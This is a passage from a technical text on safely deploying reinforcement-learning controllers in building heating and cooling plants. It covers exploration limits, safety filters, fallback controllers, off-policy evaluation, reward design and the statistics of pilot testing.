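In a simulator, the same experiment does no lasting damage, because the program restarts with an intact coil. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls this advantage "simulator omnipotence". If a policy learns on a live plant for 100,000 steps, tries something unfamiliar in 5% of them, and does lasting damage in one of every thousand such trials, it would make 5,000 trials and cause lasting damage about five times.

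### Why a controller has to try things

A controller that never explores avoids these accidents but can stay wrong indefinitely. Suppose a cooling plant can run its condenser water at 24 °C or 21 °C. The controller correctly predicts that the plant will draw 300 kW at 24 °C, but it predicts 305 kW at 21 °C, where the plant would draw 280 kW. If it always picks the setting with the lower predicted draw, it runs at 24 °C, measures 300 kW and never collects the measurement that would correct its error. The plant then wastes 20 kW for as long as the controller runs. Trying 21 °C for an hour would reveal the error, and if the plant had drawn 310 kW instead, the trial would have wasted only 10 kWh.

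Exploration does little harm as long as the plant can recover from it. Much of RL theory assumes that it always can, because it assumes ergodicity, which means that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) argues that most physical systems would break before an algorithm had explored them to any reasonable extent. According to *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), an algorithm can still converge quickly on the best policy under the weaker condition that every state is escapable. A cold office is escapable because the heating can warm it again, but a split coil is what safe-RL researchers call a fatal state.

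Reinforcement learning research often assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) drops this assumption. It proves that an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behavior in any computable environment will, under a certain condition on the true environment, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. It then proposes an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. In a building, the mentor could be an operator who varies the setpoints by hand and knows which changes are harmless.

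### An average limit and a limit at every step

To rule out harmful trials, designers have to state the plant's limits. Like the comfort allowance discussed earlier, a limit on total violation still permits short but severe violations. Take an allowance of 10 kelvin-hours over 100 hours:

v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀₀ ≤ 10

Here v_t is the number of degrees outside the limit in hour t. A policy that is 0.1 K outside the limit throughout uses exactly this allowance, and so does one that is 10 K outside for a single hour. Hardly anybody would notice 0.1 K. But if the limit says that the water in a coil must stay above 5 °C, a violation of 10 K takes it to −5 °C, where it can freeze. A limit at every step, such as

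v_t ≤ 0.5 for every t,

allows the steady 0.1 K and forbids the hour at 10 K.

Many constrained RL methods also average violations over possible futures. A policy that causes no violation in 99 winters and 1,000 kelvin-hours in the hundredth has an expected violation of 10 kelvin-hours per winter. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish limits on expected values from limits that must hold with probability one. Limits of the second kind are usually safer but reduce reward. In the simulated Brussels house, for example, hard comfort limits raised the RL policies' energy use by about a third.

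Per-step and cumulative limits can each be rewritten as the other. *FISAR* (2020) points out that a per-step limit becomes a cumulative one if the designers count violations and allow none. If they allow even one, an excursion of 0.6 K counts the same as one of 10 K. Wachi and colleagues turn a cumulative limit into a per-step one by tracking how much of the allowance remains. Once the policy has used 7 of its 10 kelvin-hours, the next hour may add at most 3. This enforces the total, though the policy could still use all 10 in the first hour.

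For a fatal state, designers may prefer to limit the probability of ever reaching it. That probability is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step:

P(at least one failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

A controller that acts every five minutes takes about 105,000 steps a year. To guarantee that the chance of a split coil in a year is less than 1%, the designers would have to keep the chance at each step below roughly one in ten million, which is far too low to measure on the plant itself.

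Some algorithms meet the limits only once training has converged, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a live plant. Lagrangian training is usually one of these, since its penalty rises in response to violations that have already happened. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) find that methods that keep every intermediate policy safe tend to be more conservative. These methods also need more to start from, such as exact equations for the plant, a digital twin or an initial policy that is already safe.

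### Bounds, rates and run times

Engineers therefore put fixed protections between the policy and the equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes in detail most of the common ones, which DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane used in cooling trials at two real facilities.

The simplest protection is a bound on each action. In one of the plants, the policy could request chiller water only between 40 and 52 °F (4.4 and 11.1 °C). Software can guarantee that a request stays within bounds by checking the number before sending it, but it can't guarantee that the result is safe. The policy could also run zero to three chillers, since cold weather sometimes lets the plant cool water without them. But the same bound allows zero chillers on a hot afternoon, when the building would overheat. Bounds protect a plant only if every permitted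 combination of actions is safe in every condition, or if something else catches the unsafe combinations.

A limit on the rate of change guarantees that consecutive commands never differ by more than a set amount:

a_t = the policy's proposal, moved if necessary to lie between a_{t−1} − δ and a_{t−1} + δ

Limiting how fast a command can change prevents sudden jumps and gives people and feedback loops time to react. It relies on the software having the correct previous command, which a lost message can prevent, and on slow movement being safe, which it often isn't. At 10 percentage points every five minutes, a heating valve takes 40 minutes to go from 20% to 100% open. If freezing air is blowing over the coil, the coil could freeze during that delay, so designers need an exception for emergencies.

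Minimum run times protect machines from wear. In the cooling trials, no chiller could turn on and off more than once every two hours, which limited it to twelve starts a day. The limit works only if the software can tell whether the chiller is running and the plant can cope while the timer holds a machine on or off. If two chillers provide 1,000 kW of cooling each and the load falls to 900 kW, the policy may switch one off. If the load then rises to 1,200 kW an hour later, the timer blocks a restart for another hour. For that hour the plant is 200 kW short, so 200 kWh of heat stays in the building. A rule that protects the compressor can therefore cause a temperature violation unless the controller predicts the load two hours ahead before it switches a chiller off.

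### Filters that predict

A predictive safety filter makes such predictions for every action. In the version that *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) sets out, the policy proposes an action u_L, and the filter solves

minimise ‖u₀ − u_L‖

subject to x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), with every x_i and u_i within its limits and x_N in a safe final set

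The x values are predicted states, starting from the measured one, and f is the model of the plant. The filter searches for a plan of N actions that breaks no limit and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal. The plan must end in a state from which a simple, trusted controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. If the proposal can be the first action of such a plan, the filter passes it unchanged. If no such plan exists, the filter continues with the last plan it found, and when that runs out, the trusted controller takes over.

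The heated room from earlier illustrates one step of the filter. The room has a heat capacity of 5 kWh per degree, and the model gives a heat loss of 0.20 kW per degree. It is −5 °C outside, and the room must not fall below 18 °C. At 18.5 °C, the policy proposes switching the heater off for an hour. The model predicts that the room would lose heat at 4.7 kW and cool to 17.6 °C by the end of the hour. The smallest change that keeps the room at 18 °C is to heat at 2.2 kW, so the filter sends that command instead.

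If the real heat loss is 30% higher, the room loses 6.1 kW and falls to 17.7 °C, even with the filter. Planning for 18.3 °C instead of 18 °C would have raised the heating to 3.7 kW and kept the room just above its limit. Designers can add such margins, but the room then gets extra heating on every day when the model is right. A faulty sensor has a similar effect. If the model is perfect but the thermometer reads half a degree too high, the filter again sets the heating to 2.2 kW, and the room ends at about 17.5 °C.

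Once the room is at 17.7 °C, no plan can keep every temperature above 18 °C. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small deviations from the model can leave a filter without a valid plan in this way. They propose solving a second, relaxed problem, which always has a solution, to steer the plant back to where the original filter works. They demonstrate this method on numerical examples.

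A filter can also work against a policy that trained without it. The policy may keep proposing actions that the filter changes, and the valve may chatter between the two. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) included the filter in training so that the policy could learn to account for it, and reports better performance, with tests on a simulated and a real drone. In *FAITH* (2026), which presents a learned filter for systems with many dimensions, leaving the filter's effects out of training reduced the policy's reward and made safety slightly worse. A filter that respects every limit may still let the plant swing back and forth within those limits. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (2024) therefore adds a stability requirement, partly to reduce stress on actuators.

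Computing exactly which states are safe does not scale to large plants. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives the limit as six continuous dimensions, and the cooling controller used 50 measurements. Developers can train a neural network to approximate the answer. This can greatly reduce violations, but the formal guarantee is lost unless something else supplies it, such as a known safe stopping point. Stopping is an option for a car but not for a hospital's ventilation. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a filter without a plant model, but the system in it that most resembles building plant is a simulated set of four water tanks.

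Another option is to check the trained policy instead of each action. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* bounds how much the policy's output can change when its inputs change, then uses that bound to show that temperatures starting within the limits stay there. One of its policies passed with a margin of 2.003 °C. The proof applies only if the house behaves as the analysis assumes, which it may not do with an open window or a stuck valve.

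### Handing the plant back

As a last resort, the incumbent controller can take over. In the cooling trials, it ran the plant by default, and the learned controller's recommendations took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount, or if it produced no action because of a software fault or contradictory limits. The developers and Trane could also switch it off whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable. Afterwards, Trane had to flip the switch by hand before the learned controller could resume.

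Handing control back to the old rules guarantees performance no worse than theirs only after the handover, and only from the state in which the policy left the plant. If the policy has emptied a cold-water tank that the old rules expect to find full, they may not be able to cool the building that afternoon. The handover also has to happen in time, which requires a working switch and sensors that reveal the problem. A thermometer stuck at a comfortable 21 °C would disable both the filter and the fallback. A freeze thermostat with its own sensor, wired directly to the fan, is a cheap defence against that.

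### Two cooling plants under a learned controller

One site was a university, where a central plant cooled several buildings, and the other was a commercial complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, the controller chose values for up to twelve settings every five minutes, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of machines running. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. The team adapted the algorithm from one that Google had used to cool its data centres.

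The team trained ten neural networks offline on recorded data. Given a state and an action, the networks predicted the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 measurements that had limits would reach. The team retrained them every day on records that included the previous day's operation, so the program learned from its own actions without changing its policy during the day.

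The managers' requirements became 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements, and the team treated them differently. Limits on actions had to hold without exception. At every step, the program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all 59. Limits on measurements concern the future, which nobody can guarantee, and the managers tolerated small violations. Here the program discarded an action unless

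μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the spread between them and u is the limit. (For a lower limit, the signs reverse.) If the water must stay at or below 7.2 °C and the prediction is 7.0 °C, the action passes with a spread of 0.1 °C and fails with a spread of 0.4 °C. The more the networks disagree, the further the plant stays from its limit.

From the remaining actions, the program usually took the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement. In 5% of cases, about 14 times a day, it explored by choosing at random, with a preference for actions with low predicted energy use and high disagreement. It had already removed actions that seemed likely to break a limit, so it explored only among those it expected to be safe. This is a sensible compromise, but its safety depends on the predictions, which are least reliable for untried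 actions.

The 15-minute forecasts were also far too short for the chiller decision governed by the two-hour rule, so the team handled it separately, with hand-written rules based on engineering knowledge and past data. The team left out the order in which chillers take turns because that choice affects the plant for weeks.

To measure savings, the team alternated the learned controller and the incumbent daily for three months at each site. It discarded the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, compared with an incumbent that Trane had already tuned. This experimental design is among the better ones in the HVAC literature because the season, building and equipment were nearly the same for both controllers.

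The savings cover only the cooling plant, so the comparison would miss any extra electricity used if warmer water made fans elsewhere in the buildings work harder. The savings also grew during the trial, and the team gives more data, software fixes and autumn weather as possible reasons. They were smallest when it was hot and the load was high, probably because there are few ways to run machines that are near full capacity. The trials took place between seasons, so savings over a full year could differ.

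The learned controller stayed within the measurement limits most of the time, about as often as the existing controller did. That is reassuring about comfort as the managers defined it, but two controllers that stay within the limits equally often can differ in how far they go past a limit.

### What the developers found difficult

Defining the limits took some of the most patient work of any problem the team reports. The facility managers had never needed to write their requirements down so exactly. One limit was a nested formula of minimums and maximums over six quantities, some of which changed over time. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left no permitted action. At other times the existing controller did things that the learned controller was forbidden to do, and some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. Each case required a discussion with Trane, which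 usually led to relaxing a rule. An overly strict rule wastes energy, but a rule that engineers relax because it gets in the way may have had a purpose that nobody remembered.

Evaluation was difficult because the plant kept changing. Heat exchangers foul over months and recover when someone cleans them, and sensors drift until someone recalibrates them. Comparing two versions of the controller would have needed a long side-by-side run, and there was no time for one during the trials. The team therefore can't tell how much any single safeguard contributed.

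Limited data also weakened the predictions. The incumbent controller's data hardly varied, so the team eventually trained only on data from the learned controller, which was about a tenth as much. It also cut the 176 available measurements to 50 so that the networks would respond to actions. The team found sensors that were stuck, jumped suddenly or used different units from the limits they were checked against. Mismatched units can make a limit useless while the software reports no violation.

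Whether a controller keeps a plant within its limits can depend on which sensor is accurate. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave a reading of 45 °F in the main pipe. The team counts this as an improvement, which it is if the main pipe's thermometer was right. But the controller had no way to tell which thermometer was right, and if it was the chiller's, the water was 2 °F too warm and the controller had learned to exploit a faulty reading.

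### A teacher that takes over

Newer methods try to let a policy learn on the real system while a second controller guards it. In a design by Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, a "student" learns by RL, a "teacher" based on a physical model handles only safety, and a trigger decides which of them is in control. The student has control within an inner zone that is smaller than the safe region:

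safe region: |s| < c, inner zone: |s| < η·c, with η between 0 and 1

In a cooling plant, s could be the deviation of the water temperature from 7 °C, with the limit c set at 2 K. If η is 0.75, the teacher takes over at a deviation of 1.5 K, which leaves 0.5 K to allow for delays in computing, communication and valves. The teacher then aims for a smaller deviation, say 0.9 K, and returns control to the student once the system is back in the inner zone. The student also learns from the teacher's actions, and training uses more of these examples when the system is closer to its limits.

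The teacher refits its model to the latest measurements each time it takes over. Mao and colleagues prove that the teacher keeps the system safe as long as the mismatch between this model and reality stays below a known bound. They acknowledge that it won't always do so, and add a mechanism that estimates the mismatch from the same sensors and compensates for it.

They tested the method on a real four-legged robot indoors, a simulated four-legged robot crossing rough and icy ground, and a cart that balances a pole. The real robot started from a policy trained in simulation. After five minutes of runs, each lasting 15 seconds, the student could walk safely with the teacher switched off. With the teacher active, the robot withstood kicks, pushes and a sudden load of about 4 pounds. On the simulated course, two older designs with a fixed backup controller failed, one in a fall and the other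 in a collision, which supports the warning that a backup controller is reliable only when its assumptions hold.

The teacher also completed that course alone. Adding the student cut the robot's travel time by about 18% and its energy use by 19%, so learning improved performance, while most of the safety came from the physical model. This arrangement is attractive for buildings because a simple thermal model is often good enough to hold a temperature.

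But nobody has shown that the method works in a building or a chemical plant. Its proof doesn't carry over directly because it assumes actions that vary continuously within limits, whereas a chiller is on or off and may have to stay that way for two hours. Repeated trials can also take much longer in a building. A robot can repeat a 15-second run twenty times in an afternoon, but an office can be warmed before people arrive only once each working day, so twenty repetitions take about a month.

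## Judging a controller before it is switched on

Before a new policy has run a building, the owner has no results from it, only records of how the building behaved under the existing controller and perhaps a simulator. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how a different policy would have performed. It works only if the records include the kinds of action the new policy would take, and building records often don't.

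### Reweighting old records

One family of methods, importance sampling, keeps the recorded results but counts some more than others. Each recorded action a in state s gets an importance weight, the new policy's probability of taking it divided by the old one's:

weight = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Suppose the old controller ran a fan at low speed three-quarters of the time, using 2 kWh an hour, and at high speed the rest of the time, using 6 kWh. A new policy would choose each speed half the time. Records at low speed then get a weight of 2/3 and records at high speed a weight of 2, so the estimate for the new policy is

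0.75 × 2/3 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 × 6 = 4 kWh an hour

This is correct, although nobody has run the new policy or built a model of the fan.

A real day contains many decisions, and each one affects the situation in which the next is made, so the weight for a whole day is the product of the weights for its steps. Suppose the new policy always takes an action that the old controller took a tenth of the time. Each matching step has a weight of 10, so a day of 24 matching hourly steps has a weight of 10²⁴. Every other day has a weight of zero because it contains at least one action the new policy would never take. Only about one day in 10²⁴ would match throughout, so ten years of records would almost certainly give an estimate of zero for the building's energy use.

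Small disagreements also compound, because the weights of the steps are multiplied together. If every five-minute step in a day had a weight of 1.1, the day's total weight would be more than 800 billion. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that the error of such estimates can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Rule-based controllers cause a worse problem because a rule always takes the same action in a given state, so every other action has a probability of zero. If the new policy chooses one of those other actions, calculating its weight would require dividing by zero, and the records contain no result to reweight. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) sets out the usual requirement, called coverage, that the old policy must have had some chance of producing every combination of state and action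 that the new one could reach.

Foobot's *Hopes*, a software library for off-policy evaluation, treats fixed rules as if they had a small probability of taking every action. This avoids division by zero, but according to its documentation it introduces bias and may increase the variance. It also can't supply missing results. If a valve has never been below 20% on a hot afternoon, assigning a small probability to that setting doesn't reveal how warm the room would have become.

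### Ten policies in a fitted model

*Towards Off-policy Evaluation as a Prerequisite for Real-world Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2020) examined which off-policy evaluation methods suit building data. The team ruled out importance sampling because it requires data from a controller that chooses its actions partly at random, and most buildings run on fixed rules. Hybrid methods, which combine importance weights with a model, have the same requirement.

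The team fitted a model to the old records and ran each new policy in it. Each simulated day starts at midnight from a recorded state. At each step, the policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next temperature, and the program adds the energy cost and a penalty for discomfort to the day's total. The model can estimate the effect of an action that never appears in the records, but only by extrapolating.

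The "historical" records came from an EnergyPlus simulation of a 600 m² university workspace, where a proportional controller set the heating-water temperature from January to March. The fitted model was linear and used the last twelve quarter-hourly room temperatures, the water temperature and outside influences such as weather. Its typical error was 0.14 °C in weather from another year.

The ten policies were snapshots of one neural network at different stages of learning to imitate the proportional controller. On average, the method's estimates were off by 1.84% for energy cost and 14.1% for comfort cost. It consistently overestimated the costs but ranked the policies almost correctly, so an engineer could still have used it to pick the best one. The imitation error alone would have been a poor guide, because it kept falling as training continued, while energy cost was lowest at the twentieth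 pass through the data and comfort cost at the thirtieth.

Chen and colleagues also tried to estimate the uncertainty in their results. They drew 100 random samples from the records, with replacement, and fitted a new model to each. For one policy they examined in detail, the true energy cost fell within its 95% interval, but the true comfort penalty did not. Resampling can't reveal a gap in the data, because if no record shows the heating off on a cold morning, none of the 100 samples will show it either.

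This was a favourable test because all ten policies acted much like the controller that had produced the records. The 1.84% error is therefore poor evidence of how well the method would predict the energy use of a policy with a new strategy, which is usually what an owner wants. The study also did not test the method on records from a real building.

### Joining steps from different days

Another method needs neither importance weights nor a model that predicts temperatures. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced fitted Q evaluation, which estimates the total future cost of taking an action and then following the new policy. For each recorded step, with cost c and next state s′, the program calculates a target:

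y = c + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

Q is the current estimate of future cost, π(s′) is the action the new policy would take next, and γ is the discount factor. The program fits a new Q to these targets by ordinary regression, then recalculates the targets and repeats. Fitted Q evaluation differs from Q-learning in that its targets use π(s′) instead of the best available next action.

Suppose a new policy heats a cold room at six and switches the heater off at seven, once the room is warm. On Monday the old controller heated the room at both hours, at a cost of 2 each time. On Tuesday the room was already warm at seven, and the controller left the heater off, at a cost of 0.5 for slight discomfort. No recorded day matches the new policy. The first round of fitting gives a cost of 0.5 for leaving the heater off at seven. With no discounting, the second round adds this to the cost of heating at six on Monday,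 which gives 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for the new policy.

The method avoids the product of 24 weights by joining steps from different days. It still needs each step, or a very similar one, to be in the records. If the old controller had never switched the heater off in a warm room at seven, the regression would have to extrapolate that cost from other situations. Engineers can also run the method separately for energy and for each limit. Le and colleagues used it this way to check whether policies met constraints in a navigation task and simulated car racing.

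According to *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025), the repeated fitting in fitted Q-evaluation may not settle on an answer when the new policy visits different states from the old one, even if the regression is flexible enough to represent the right answer. The paper proposes giving more weight to recorded states that the new policy would visit often, but those weights also have to come from data.

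In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues compared 33 evaluation methods in thousands of experiments and found that none was consistently best. Fitted Q evaluation was among the better ones, especially with little data, but it came within 10% of the best method in only 23.7% of the experimental conditions. Three of the four researchers had introduced that method, so they weren't neutral. Fitted models of the kind used in the Berkeley Lab study were often among the worst of the regression-based methods in complicated tasks, because small prediction errors compound over many steps.

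The benchmark tasks were small graphs, grid mazes, a car climbing a hill and a driving game. A building changes more slowly and engineers understand its physics better, so a fitted model may do better there. How well the records cover the new policy's behavior probably matters in either case. In one comparison, lengthening the task increased the error about tenfold, while a comparable increase in the disagreement between the old and new policies increased it about a hundredfold. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) mixed records from the policy under test with records from a very different one, and most methods became less accurate as the share of relevant records fell.

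Most of these methods also assume that the old controller acted only on information in the records. If operators acted for unrecorded reasons, the estimates can reflect the kind of false cause described earlier.

### The simulator that a hotel team gave up

Ali and colleagues describe a project in two hotels. At the first, their valve policy runs in shadow mode. At the second, a separate model estimates how much energy the hotel would use under its ordinary controls. The evidence about the policy and the evidence about savings therefore come from different buildings.

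The team had no physics simulator and no permission to experiment, so it first built a simulator from the hotel's records. The simulator predicted the effect of a valve position from the temperature changes that followed the seven most similar recorded moments. Suppose the policy tries closing the valve in a hot room at three in the afternoon. The existing controls always opened the valve in that situation, so it may be open in all seven moments. The simulator would then predict that the room will cool, even though the valve is closed.

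For most units, the simulated valve had no real effect on temperature. For some, the simulator had learned a false causal link that feedback records suggest, that opening the valve heats the room. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use fell as the valve opened, although the two rose together in the raw data. The team added a correction that forced energy use to rise as the valve opened, which also cut the error in six-hour energy predictions by a factor of about six.

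Training in this simulator failed in several ways. One run showed no improvement in 600,000 steps because the simulator did not respond to the policy's actions. In another, the network that estimates future reward produced values as low as −34,000, although with the team's discount factor of 0.98, a reward of −1 at every step forever adds up to only −50.

Ali and colleagues report that, in simulation, a trained policy reduced comfort violations on one unit from 57.4% to 42.3% and energy use by about 10%. Given the faults above, this result provides little evidence about the hotel.

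The team abandoned the simulator, partly because it required separate training on powerful hardware for each site. A policy trained from scratch also kept moving into situations that the records did not cover. Every remedy that worked pulled the policy back towards recorded situations, where the team could learn from the records directly, as the second version of the controller does every night.

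Some simulators do better. Manjavacas and colleagues used a simulated pilot study and then a digital twin to compare rewards, algorithms and sets of sensor inputs before deploying a controller in the Madrid house. This use is less demanding, because a simulator can help engineers reject bad designs even if it cannot predict how much a good one would save.

### How a closed valve could earn reward

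The team also had to correct its reward. The energy part compares energy use E with a target T:

score = −α (E − T) if E is at or above T
score = +β (T − E) if E is below T

With a positive β, the policy earns a bonus for using less energy than the target, and the easiest way to get it is to close the valve. The comfort penalty reaches its maximum of 1 when the temperature is 2 °C off target. The deployed version weights comfort at 0.4 and energy at 0.6. Suppose β is 1 and a closed valve brings energy use 0.8 below the target in the reward's scaled units. The policy then gains 0.48 for energy and loses at most 0.4 for comfort, so closing the valve yields a net gain however hot the room becomes.

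The team set β to zero, which removes the bonus. The comfort penalty is still capped, so a room that is 3 °C too warm is penalized no more than one that is 2 °C too warm. In one simulated run, the policy spent between 11 and 51% of its steps more than 2 °C off target, where the penalty does not grow with the error. The energy penalty above the target has no cap, and a large enough one could still outweigh the comfort penalty.

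### What shadow mode can show

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, recommends a sequence of tests before full deployment. Engineers evaluate the policy on recorded situations, stress it in a simulator, replay data through a digital twin and then run it in shadow mode. They then move to a canary deployment, in which the policy controls a small part of the system, with safeguards. Shadow mode is the last step without risk to the plant, because the existing controller still issues every command.

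In shadow mode, the new policy proposes actions while the existing controller runs the building, so the test can't show what the policy's actions would have done. Suppose a room is at 24 °C, the existing controller opens the cooling valve to 60% and the policy proposes 30%. Five minutes later the room is still at 24 °C because the valve was at 60%. If 30% would have let the room warm by 0.1 °C every five minutes, it would have reached 26.4 °C after two hours. But the policy keeps receiving readings of 24 °C, because the existing controller keeps correcting the room. The effects of the policy's mistakes never accumulate, and the test doesn't show how the policy would respond at 26.4 °C.

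A good policy and a bad one can propose equally unusual actions. For example, a policy might propose running the cooling at 30%, well below the logged setting. This would save energy if the policy is responding to a cloudy afternoon forecast, but would leave the room hot if it is responding to a faulty sensor. An engineer can judge some of these cases from physics, but the log contains no measured outcome for the proposed action in either case.

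Shadow mode is still useful for finding faults that don't depend on the outcome. Since 19 September 2026, the first version of the hotel controller has run this way on 104 units, with a fixed policy trained in the abandoned simulator. It took less than a fifth of a second to compute a decision for the 95 units that were sending data at the time. The proposed valve openings rose with room temperature, as they should for cooling (correlation 0.55).

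The live data exposed other problems besides the erratic proposals for fan-coil units. The fans in these units were off in 23% of the readings, but the training records had treated them as always on. An energy meter needed repair, so the team couldn't calculate energy results even for the existing controls. Separate software tests found 78 of 104 units labelled as active although the system was correctly withholding their commands. That error did no harm, but the opposite error, sending commands to units labelled as inactive, would have given an untested policy control of the valves.

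For the second version, the team replayed sixty days of records in two and a half days. Without the later corrections, the policy drifted far from the incumbent and its value estimates were badly wrong. After 55,000 training steps, it predicted a return of about −2, far better than anything the hotel had achieved, where the records gave −30.

The team now scores each nightly version on Sundays that it keeps out of training. It uses four measures:

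- how far the proposed valve positions are from the existing controller's
- how closely the predicted returns match the recorded ones
- fitted Q evaluation, which the team trusts only for the direction of a change
- the share of large disagreements that go the physically sensible way, such as opening a cooling valve further in a room that is too warm

If the predicted returns are off by more than 5 on average, the team disregards the measures that depend on them. The team also set pass criteria in advance for a four-week live test. One criterion is that the typical proposal must stay within 5 percentage points of the earlier policy's. A policy could meet all these criteria without saving any energy. The preprint contains no results from the live test.

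Ali and colleagues distinguish five levels of evidence, and the table compares them with what the project has done.

| Evidence | What it can establish | State of the hotel project |
|---|---|---|
| Paired runs in a simulator | Performance in that simulator | Done, in a simulator the team has abandoned |
| Scores on recorded days | How the policy relates to the data | Sixty-day replay done, live results unpublished |
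| Shadow mode | Whether proposals are sensible on live data | Under way on 104 units |
| Active pilot | Actual comfort and energy use | Not started |
| Certified savings | Energy saved compared with the old controls | Baseline model built for the other hotel |

At the time of the preprint, the hotel's equipment had not carried out any commands from either version of the RL controller. All the results come from the developers. They conclude from the replay that the controller is fit to take control, but not that it would outperform the existing controls. Even the claim that it is fit goes beyond the published evidence, because the proposals for fan-coil units were erratic and results for the corrected version are missing.

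The software's test for leaving shadow mode is also lenient. A unit can become active after five hours if the predicted violation rate is below 40%, although an operator must separately mark it as live before any command reaches the equipment. Still, the preprint is unusually useful because it reports so many failures.

### How many quiet days are enough

Suppose the owner goes ahead with a pilot and nothing goes wrong for a month. To judge how reassuring that is, let p be the chance of a serious failure on any one day, and assume that days are independent. The chance of n days without a failure is then

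(1 − p)ⁿ

If this is less than 5%, the owner can reject that failure rate with 95% confidence. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives approximately

n = 3/p

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the daily failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the controller needs about 3,000 independent days without a failure, or more than eight years. Thirty quiet days only rule out rates above roughly one in ten. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement for the 1-in-1,000 limit rises to about 4,700 days.

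A 29-day pilot in 104 hotel units provides less evidence than 3,016 independent days would, because the units share the same policy, weather and chilled water supply, and one bad forecast or software update could affect them all at once. A pilot in October also doesn't test the controller in a summer heat wave. Running the controller in many different buildings and climates would provide more nearly independent evidence, but an owner can't get that from one pilot. Days in shadow mode don't count at all, since the policy had no opportunity to cause a failure.

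A limit of 1 failure in 1,000 days may be too loose for serious harm, since it allows one failure every two years and nine months. That might be acceptable for an overheated office but not for a burst coil. To show that a burst happens less than once in a hundred years of operation, the owner would need about 300 years of records without a burst. Evidence that the building is protected from rare damage therefore has to come mostly from the fixed protections. Engineers can test a freeze thermostat in an afternoon by cooling its sensor.

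### Savings against a building that no longer exists

An active pilot can measure energy use, but not what the old controller would have used on the same days. That missing figure is the counterfactual baseline. Analysts usually fit a model to days under the old controls, apply it to the weather during the pilot, and subtract:

saving = predicted energy use − measured energy use

The second hotel's model is a change-point regression, a common type. It assumes that cooling energy stays roughly constant in mild weather and rises in a straight line once the average outdoor temperature exceeds 20.25 °C. Other terms account for humidity and the calendar. In an invented example, a model predicts 3,000 kWh a day plus 200 kWh for each degree above that point, so it predicts 4,600 kWh for a day that averages 28.25 °C. If the meter shows 4,300 kWh, the estimated saving is 300 kWh, or 6.5%.

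A baseline model can have two kinds of error, bias and random error (RMI, 2017). Bias is how far its total prediction is too high or too low. Random error is how far individual predictions miss, and analysts usually express it as the CV(RMSE), the typical error divided by average energy use. Berkeley Lab guidance suggests a CV(RMSE) below 25% for the period used to fit the model (LBNL, 2019).

Ali and colleagues tested 295 candidate models and chose a linear one that did about as well as the best alternative and was easier to explain. Over a 46-day period not used to fit it, the model predicted a hotel's total energy use to within 0.07%, though daily errors can cancel in the total. In a 43-day validation period, its bias was 7.85%, above the team's 5% limit. The hotel had started using 26% more energy than a year earlier for the same peak heat and humidity. A 7.85% bias could hide a real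 5% saving or create a false one.

Retraining the baseline on a longer history reduced its error in total energy use from 6.05% to 1.38% on one test period. The team therefore plans to refit it every quarter, using only days when the old controls ran the hotel. Once the new controller takes over, there will be no new days of that kind unless the team sometimes switches back to the old controls.

### Four weeks or seven months

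Guideline 14, published by ASHRAE, the American society of HVAC engineers, gives a formula for the uncertainty of a saving as a share of the saving itself:

uncertainty = t × 1.26 × CV × √[(n/n′)(1 + 2/n)/m] / F

F is the saving as a fraction of energy use, m is the number of pilot days, and CV is the baseline's random error. The factor t depends on the confidence level and is about 1 for 68% and 2 for 95%. The baseline uses n days of data, but they are worth only n′ independent days because errors tend to persist. If the hotel is full on Tuesday, it is probably full on Wednesday, and the model will miss in the same direction on both. With a correlation of 0.70 between one day's error and the next,

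n′ = 365 × (1 − 0.70)/(1 + 0.70) ≈ 64

A year of records is therefore worth about two months of independent ones.

Ali and colleagues estimate that, with a CV of 8.6%, a pilot needs about four weeks to measure a 10% saving to within half its value at 68% confidence, and about four months to do the same for a 5% saving. For a 10% saving, the range would be 5 to 15%, and about one in three such ranges would miss the true value.

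If the owner wants 95% confidence that there is any saving, four weeks is too short. The standard error would be 5 percentage points, so the estimated saving would have to reach almost 10% to pass. A controller that truly saves 10% would pass only about half the time. The table applies the same formula to stricter requirements, using a normal approximation.

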